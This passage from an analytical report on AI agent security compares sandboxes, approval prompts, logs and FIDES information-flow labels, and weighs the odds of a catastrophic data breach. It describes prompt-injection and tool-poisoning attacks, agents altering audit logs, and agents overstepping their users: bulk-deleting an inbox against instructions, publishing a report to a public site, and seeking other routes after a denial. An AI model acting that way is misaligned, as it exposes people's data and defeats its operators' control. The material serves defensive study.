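|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject commands or run downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
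| Cross from one user or skill to another (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Get past the sandbox to protected files, settings or credentials (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact strangers or arbitrary websites (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alter logs or evade the security audit (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, failed every test. The other three agents stopped 13 of the 15 attacks on their sandboxes. But all four agents let one user read another user's sessions and sent messages to strangers. A sandbox around the machine doesn't prevent either, because both use functions the agent is supposed to have.

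The totals rank the agents only roughly. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent. Four didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features.

Sandboxes have failed before, for example through a shared service that the sandbox didn't cover, so they work best as one limit among several. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

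### Human approval

An approval prompt can stop an action that no rule anticipated, provided that the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do read some of what they see.

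In a controlled study for the same article, 1,053 paid testers did coding work while the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

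Anthropic published these results in support of a product, an automatic check that reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so adding a human reviewer would have improved it very little in this study. Anthropic also describes a case from its own offices in which no attacker was involved. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the check blocked the attempt.

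The check is a model, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past it. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research prepared. This unreliability is the main objection in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* to using one model to guard another. Nobody can prove that the guard will refuse what it should without an exact specification of what that is.

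Studies by others also suggest that reviewers' attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. This suggests that the reviewers changed rather than the code, unless all three agents improved at the same pace.

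Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what would happen (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request.

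Fewer and clearer approval prompts might help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to the action's actual effect. Agents using these designs completed all 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether real people would read the prompts.

### Rate limits and logs

A rate limit caps how many records or messages an agent can handle in a given time. The internal tool at WorkOS had none, so a misbehaving agent could copy records in bulk. A rate limit doesn't stop someone who takes a few records at a time or spreads the theft over many sessions.

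An operator can use logs to find out whose data the agent read and whom to notify, though logs don't stop a breach by themselves. This works only if the agent can't change the logs. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, attackers could alter the logs of three of the four agents. The usual remedy is to write the log to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not edit them.

### FIDES and the tracking of information

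Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the agent works. This lets it detect that a harmless-looking reply contains a line from a confidential file, or that the agent is sending the reply because a stranger asked for it by email. None of the previous controls can do this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft that uses this approach.

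Each piece of data has two labels. One states whether it is trusted, meaning that no attacker could have written it, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent produces z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who could read both sources may read the result. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels. The operator can set two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it, and data may go only to people on its list of readers.

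In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads a message from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't authorised to see them. A reply based on both messages can go only to people allowed to read both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. The rule prevents this leak even though Marco hasn't attacked the agent.

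With an ordinary agent, these rules soon block nearly everything. Once the model has read one stranger's email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the plan. For the support agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent fetches a ticket. Because strangers write tickets, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
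2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the ticket concerns a delivery, a refund or a login. The software restricts the answer to one of those three words.
3. The planning model reads the word. An attacker can influence which of the three it is but can't fit an instruction into it, so the operator may choose to accept it.
4. The planning model fetches the record of the customer whose account opened the ticket. The second model drafts a reply from the ticket and the record, and the software stores the draft in another variable, which only that customer and the support staff may read.
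5. The checking program compares the recipient with the permitted readers, then lets the reply go.

Hidden text in the ticket could still make the second model write nonsense that the customer would receive. But the hidden text couldn't make the planning model fetch other customers' records, because the planning model never receives that text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, without the restricted answers of step 2. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against an agent with FIDES but no rules, and none against an agent with FIDES and the rules. The zero is not very surprising, because they had labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, whereas a company has to guess which fields an attacker could write to.

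The rules had a considerable cost in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking. These results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

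Some of the loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, and the rules can't distinguish this from prompt injection. Some of the loss also occurred because the model often confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so newer models would probably lose less than the table shows.

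The guarantee also has gaps, because FIDES blocks direct flows of data but an outsider can still infer data from the agent's behaviour. If an agent emails a clinic only when a patient's test is positive, anyone who sees it send the email learns the result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES for this and warns that attackers can leak data efficiently this way. FIDES also relies on the tools being trustworthy, so it offers no defence against a malicious skill. Finally, the user may be the only permitted reader of a summary of a hundred documents, which makes it safe but hard to share.

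*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, introduces a successor called Prudentia. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so it can avoid plans the rules would block. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

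Vouching for a document is riskier than approving a single action. If a user vouches for an email that lists ten jobs and doesn't notice a hidden eleventh, the agent will do that one too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a human reviewer would stop malicious actions, but most of Anthropic's testers failed to do so.

Other designs may let agents complete more tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which splits work between two models in a similar way to CaMeL, an earlier design. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks under its rules as CaMeL did.

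Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It also worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's tool server, which marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post to a public page, which blocks the theft of private code through a public bug report. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is still experimental and doesn't cover all tools.

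### The healthcare deployment

*Caging the Agents* is one of the few accounts of a company trying to combine such controls. Maiti is a security executive at the company and runs a security firm. The design has four layers: a sandbox called gVisor, the credential proxy, the allowlists, and labels in the prompt that mark untrusted text. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which hardly matters because the model takes at least half a second to answer. Maiti considers the prompt labels the weakest layer because they work only if the model follows them.

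The paper has better evidence for the problem than for the solution. On 11 March, an auditing agent found twelve keys in one agent's shell settings, and two configuration files that any program on their machines could read. It fixed all the high-severity findings the same day, and six of the nine machines had no serious problems. But the auditing agent could log in to all nine machines, so it had the widest access of any agent there, which made it the most attractive target.

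The four-layer design was still a plan for a future migration. The machines in use had firewalls, tighter file permissions and some web address filtering, but no credential proxy or gVisor sandbox. Maiti describes 90 days of results, although the dates in the paper span about five weeks.

The claim that the design covers nine of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos* is based on matching each case to a layer of the design, and nobody repeated the attacks. At least one match looks doubtful. Maiti relies partly on the allowlist to prevent the disclosure of 124 emails, but the agent gave the list of emails to someone it was already talking to, presumably over a channel that the allowlist would have to permit.

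Maiti had little official guidance to follow when writing in March 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had announced an initiative on standards for AI agents the month before, with identity, authorisation and security as its priorities, but had not yet published instructions for putting them into practice. American health privacy rules already require access controls and records of activity, and Maiti argues that these requirements apply to agents too. The NCSC's advice to limit the impact of prompt injection is more direct.

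### The support agent under each control

Suppose the support agent handles one ticket per session. It can query the customer database, run shell commands and reply to the sender. Each reply can hold 10,000 characters, enough for 50 customer records of 200 characters each. A session ends after 20 replies. An attacker gains full control of the agent by sending it a ticket.

| Control, used alone | Records one hijacked session could expose | Cost in usefulness |
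|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | None |
| Database login that expires after 15 minutes | 2,000,000, if the database can export them in that time | Long jobs have to log in again |
| Database login without payment details or staff notes | 2,000,000, with less in each | The agent can't answer billing questions |
| Rights of the customer who wrote the ticket | At most 1, and none if the sender really is that customer | The agent can't trace a parcel to another customer's address |
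| Connections only to the database, ticket system and model provider | 1,000 (20 replies of 50 records) | The agent can't check a courier's website until someone adds it to the list |
| Sandbox that protects the machine's other files | 2,000,000 | Someone has to configure each new tool |
| Human approval of every command and reply | 2,000,000, if the approver misses one export command | An employee has to read everything |
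| Limit of 20 records per session, enforced by the database | 20 | The agent can't find all customers affected by a fault |
| Logs | 2,000,000, but the retailer knows whose | The logs hold customer data and need protection themselves |
| FIDES-style labels on every tool | None directly, though behaviour may give hints | Tickets that require the agent to follow a customer's instructions may go to a person |

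The controls work better in combination. Suppose the retailer restricts the agent's connections and also has an employee approve each reply. If the employee is as attentive as Anthropic's testers, they have a 13.6% chance of catching each bad reply. If each chance is independent and the employee ends the session at the first bad reply they catch, about six replies get out on average, or 300 records. If an employee who misses the first reply misses them all, the average is 864 records. Real staff may do better, because a reply containing fifty strangers' addresses looks more unusual than a line of code.

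An attacker can also send more than one ticket. With a limit of 20 records per session, 100,000 successful tickets could expose the whole database. If the retailer only restricted the agent's connections, 2,000 would be enough. If the agent has only the sender's rights, the attacker gains nothing by sending more tickets from the same account. The retailer could give the agent the sender's rights by default and have an employee handle tickets about misdelivered parcels. If 3% of tickets need a second customer's record, the agent could still answer the other 97%.

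## The argument that a catastrophic breach is to be expected

A retailer that combines these controls well is still one operator among a great many, and others will choose weaker protection or none. This is the starting point for the argument that a catastrophic breach is only a matter of time. It has five premises:

1. Many agents hold system-level permission.
2. Every year, some of these agents fail because an outsider manipulates them, because someone compromises a tool or credential, or because they make a mistake.
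3. Some of the failures open data on a mass scale.
4. In some of those cases, nobody stops the exposure in time.
5. So many agents are in use that even a small chance for each one adds up.

The premises are easy to accept because "some" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, but the likelihood of a breach depends on which figure is right.

### Broad access and frequent failures

Many agents almost certainly hold system-level permission. In the survey for Cequence Security, 38% of organisations gave new agents broad standing access. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) said that he and many other people run coding agents "practically as root". According to Krebs on Security, James Wilson of the security news show Risky Business says that many users install OpenClaw on a laptop without isolating it. In a cursory search, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds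 of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, where an outsider could read months of private messages.

But an agent with broad permissions doesn't always have access to much data. An agent on a personal laptop might expose a few thousand people's details. The agents that could cause a catastrophe are used by institutions with enormous databases or by integration platforms, and they are not counted separately in any of the surveys.

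Failures of some kind are certain, since they have already happened at Cline, Together AI and Meta. Attempts at manipulation also seem to be rising. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many injected instructions in outside content in May 2026 as in March. They made up nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. These figures count attempts that a filter noticed, so they are stronger evidence of attackers' interest than of their success, and better filters may account for part of the rise.

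Malicious instructions can come from the tool descriptions an agent reads, as well as from a stranger's message. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs in April 2025, a tool server presented as a source of random facts later changed its description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's number. The agent did this through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

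Better models could greatly reduce this part of the danger. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). By November, Willison thought that it may be solved, which he had previously considered impossible (Rachitsky, 2026, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*). He had warned about prompt injection for longer than almost anyone, so his change of mind is some evidence of progress. It is also consistent with the falling success rates of these attacks in tests.

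Even if Willison is right, the second premise survives, because thieves can still steal tokens and agents can still make mistakes.

### Mass scale and containment

The third premise has less support. Most failures expose a single machine or project, and none of the main incidents involving a victim's own agent is confirmed to exceed the proposed size threshold for a catastrophe. The best reason to expect a mass exposure is that integration platforms keep many organisations' credentials in one place. NHI Mgmt Group's *Customer held OAuth tokens turn platform credential stores into the threat model* describes such a platform as holding "delegated production access on behalf of other organisations".

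The danger of connecting accounts to third-party services is older than AI agents. In April 2022, thieves took OAuth tokens from Heroku and Travis CI, two services for software developers. They used the tokens to download private code from dozens of organisations, according to Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook*. Agents increase the danger mainly by giving people reasons to connect more accounts.

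Containment can fail because copying data takes so little time. If each person's record is 1,000 characters long, the records of 100 million people come to about 100 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over two hours. Many victims took longer than that to react. The Drift tokens worked for at least ten days, and WorkOS did not notice the researcher's agent for five days. Composio (2026) told affected customers to check their GitHub activity over a period of about eight hours.

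According to Hugging Face's timeline, summarised by Willison (2026), OpenAI's agents were at work for five days. Wijk and colleagues date the attack itself to 11 and 12 July, so the five days probably include the preparations. Hugging Face thought that a human could have found the same weaknesses, but that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

Operators can also struggle to stop their own agents. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk. Krebs on Security reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An agent that was forwarding her mail instead of deleting it could have sent out many messages before she stopped it.

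However, the known losses have been small. Composio lost about 0.3% of its connections, and OpenClaw was installed on about 4,000 machines through Cline, but no theft has been confirmed. It is unclear how much the victims' defences limited the losses. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for clues about a test and had no use for customers' files, and Composio hasn't explained why its intruder got no further. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a victim would stop an intruder who was trying to take everything.

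### The calculation

The fifth premise turns these chances into a forecast. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there are 100,000 deployments of agents in the world, and for each one:

- the chance that it holds system-level permission is 0.2
- if it does, the chance that it fails seriously within a year is 0.05
- if it fails, the chance that the failure opens data on a mass scale is 0.1
- if it opens that much, the chance that nobody stops the exposure in time is 0.01

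The chance that all four happen at a given deployment is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 a year. An operator could reasonably ignore a risk that small. But if the deployments fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one breach somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63% a year. Of the 100,000 deployments, 20,000 hold system-level permission, 1,000 of those fail, 100 of the failures open data on a mass scale, and on average one goes uncontained. The result is below 100% because some years have two or more such breaches and others (about 37%) have none.

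Halving any one of the four chances lowers the result to about 39%, and halving all four lowers it to about 6%. Since each has the same effect, operators should start with the one that is easiest to reduce, which is probably the share of agents with system-level permission. An operator can change that share in the settings, whereas the success rate of attacks depends largely on the companies that make the models.

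Nobody knows the real values. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of 81, and the yearly chance could be anywhere from about 1% to near certainty. The calculation shows how a risk that each operator finds negligible can be large across all operators, but it can't establish that the risk is large.

The figure of 0.1 for mass scale is especially doubtful, because few operators have enough data to reach the proposed threshold for a catastrophe. The figure might be fair if "mass scale" meant a hundred thousand people, but the threshold is far higher. If one failure in a thousand reached it, rather than one in ten, the yearly chance of a catastrophic breach would fall from 63% to about 1%.

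More deployments don't strengthen the argument much if the new agents have access to little data. A million agents that can each read one mailbox will cause plenty of small exposures, but a catastrophe would require a great many of them to fail for the same reason.

### Failures that arrive together

They could do so, because deployments aren't independent. Many use the same model, the same integration platform or the same plug-ins. Suppose the 100,000 deployments depend on 100 platforms, with 1,000 on each, and a platform that fails takes all its deployments with it. These numbers are invented too:

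| Assumption | Chance of at least one breach a year | Deployments per breach | Average number of deployments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployment fails independently, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Each platform fails as a whole, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Each platform fails as a whole, with a chance of 1 in 100 | 63% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Shared platforms make breaches rarer and larger, even if the average number of deployments breached per year stays the same. For example, a breach might happen about once in a thousand years but affect a thousand deployments. A long period without a breach is then poor evidence of safety, because most of the risk comes from a single event that hasn't happened yet.

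The average need not stay the same, however. A platform with a thousand customers' tokens attracts more skilled thieves than any one of those customers would. A 1 in 100 chance of such a platform being breached each year doesn't look absurd. Intruders took tokens from Salesloft, Context.ai, Composio and Klue within eleven months, which would match that rate if there were a little over 400 such companies. If every deployment belonged to a different organisation with confidential data, each breach of such a platform would reach the threshold for a catastrophe.

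Composio's 0.3% suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume a platform loses everything at once, but the break-in did spread to companies that built on Composio, and some of the people affected had probably never heard of it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says that the breach affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens, although Hyperagent's own systems were untouched. Mintlify replaced customers' credentials for its Slack agent and workflow product as a precaution. Its GitHub and GitLab connections were safe because they had never run through Composio.

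Buying agents from several vendors doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September in four competing coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version, but none of the four agents checked that they had received that version. An agent built into an operating system, which Whittaker warns about, would be a more extreme case.

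Sharing a platform also helps, because one company can fix a problem for everyone. Microsoft closed EchoLeak on its own servers without any action by customers, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on a single day. A hundred thousand operators each running their own software would have taken months, and some would never have fixed it. So although shared platforms make the worst breach larger, they may well reduce the number of ordinary ones.

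### Growing tolerance of unsafe practice

The calculation treats the four chances as fixed, but they could rise if operators grow careless. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who takes the term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In Willison's summary, organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules "will start baking that unsafe attitude into their culture".

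The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and managers came to accept the damage because every shuttle had returned safely. Willison sees the same habit in developers who run coding agents without protection, and admits he does the same: "every time I do it, my computer doesn't get wiped".

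Experience of this kind is a bad guide to rare disasters. Suppose each session with an unprotected agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a serious leak (again an invented number). A developer who runs 1,000 sessions then has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and may reasonably feel that precautions are a waste of time. If 100,000 developers each run 1,000 sessions, there will be about 10,000 leaks.

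A long run without accidents can also mean that a practice is fairly safe, so the lack of a disaster isn't by itself evidence of complacency. Carrying on despite a warning is stronger evidence. Cline left a researcher's report unanswered for more than five weeks and acted only when he made it public. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. But this tolerance of unsafe practice isn't universal, since Google made its main fixes to Gemini CLI within a week of the June report.

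People may also accept the risk knowingly. O'Reilly argues that the economics of agents "make widespread adoption inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". On this account, better information about the danger would change little, because most operators gain more from the agent than they expect to lose. Many people whose data is at risk have no say in whether the agent is used.

### An ordinary access problem

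Many security practitioners think talk of AI disasters distracts from an old problem with known solutions. RK (2026) writes in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." RK recommends the usual remedies, such as least privilege, sandboxes, approval for serious actions and detailed logs, and thinks a better model would not fix the underlying faults.

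In *The Composio breach*, a post for the access-control company P0 Security, Brazill argues that the platform's internal systems had enough standing authority to carry an attack forward, whether it began with a confused agent or a knowledgeable intruder. NHI Mgmt Group's *Composio breach shows internal automation can become the attack path* also blames standing authority, calling it "the real failure mode". Both organizations have a commercial interest in access control, but the published facts fit their interpretation.

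The Vercel case also supports them. According to Patch Day Alert, the trouble at Context.ai began when an employee downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. The download contained a password stealer, which collected the employee's work logins. *Legacy security is the real enterprise AI bottleneck* places Vercel among several companies that treated security as optional and were breached that spring. Some experts are unimpressed even by the attack on Hugging Face. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done much the same, and that the attack is "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

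The practitioners are right about stolen tokens and excessive permissions, but they would be wrong to claim that the model never matters, as the Cline case shows. Even if the problem is ordinary, a catastrophe may still be likely. Yahoo and Change Healthcare suffered two of the largest breaches on record without AI agents being involved. Saltzer and Schroeder published the main remedies in 1975, and many companies still don't apply them. If Ptacek is right, attackers don't need the newest models, which is rather alarming.

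Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI should be understood as a normal technology, come closest to saying that the danger is overstated. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They point out that rogue behaviour became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". If that pattern holds, companies will see smaller incidents first and have time to react before a large one.

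The cases in India are a problem for this view because none of the affected organisations noticed the agents. The companies that ran the models told them about the agents, which a criminal wouldn't have done. The argument also doesn't cover a thief who steals a platform's tokens, because that requires no rogue agent.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't consider the control of agents a solved problem. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This affects the estimated chance of a breach, because known methods reduce it only where companies use them.

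### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Some forecasts were specific enough to check. *Predictions 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, said, "An agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals." The first part came true with the leak that Together AI's own coding agent caused, but the forecast also required dismissals as a result. The Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington thought such dismissals would be unfair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025). The forecast set no minimum size for the breach, so even if it fully came true, it would provide little evidence about catastrophic breaches.

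Willison made a bolder forecast on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in the summer of 2025, predicting a major breach within six months (Willison, 2025). He also said he had not yet seen anyone exploit prompt injection in earnest, because he thought few people had connected enough valuable systems to make an attack worthwhile. The Salesloft Drift theft fell within the six months and was certainly major, but the thief used stolen tokens. Willison had meant an attack by prompt injection, and he said in January 2026 that this had not happened.

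That month he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. In the worst version, a prompt injection would infect developers' computers and add itself to the software packages they publish, spreading to everyone who installed them. He admitted that he makes such a prediction every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen". The forecast has a month left to run, but the index to a November interview with Willison on *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) already includes the entry "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection".

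The altered Cline package, which appeared six weeks after the forecast, came fairly close to matching it. The attack began with an instruction injected into a bug report, but the package didn't spread itself and did no confirmed harm. Whether it spread or did harm depended on what the intruder chose to put in it.

The more often one expects such an attack, the more the missed forecasts count against the argument. About 16 months have passed since August 2025. If headline-grabbing prompt injection attacks came every six months on average, the chance of going that long without one would be about 7%. At one a year it would be about 26%, and at one a decade about 88%. The misses are therefore good evidence against the pace Willison first expected, but almost no evidence against a once-a-decade disaster.
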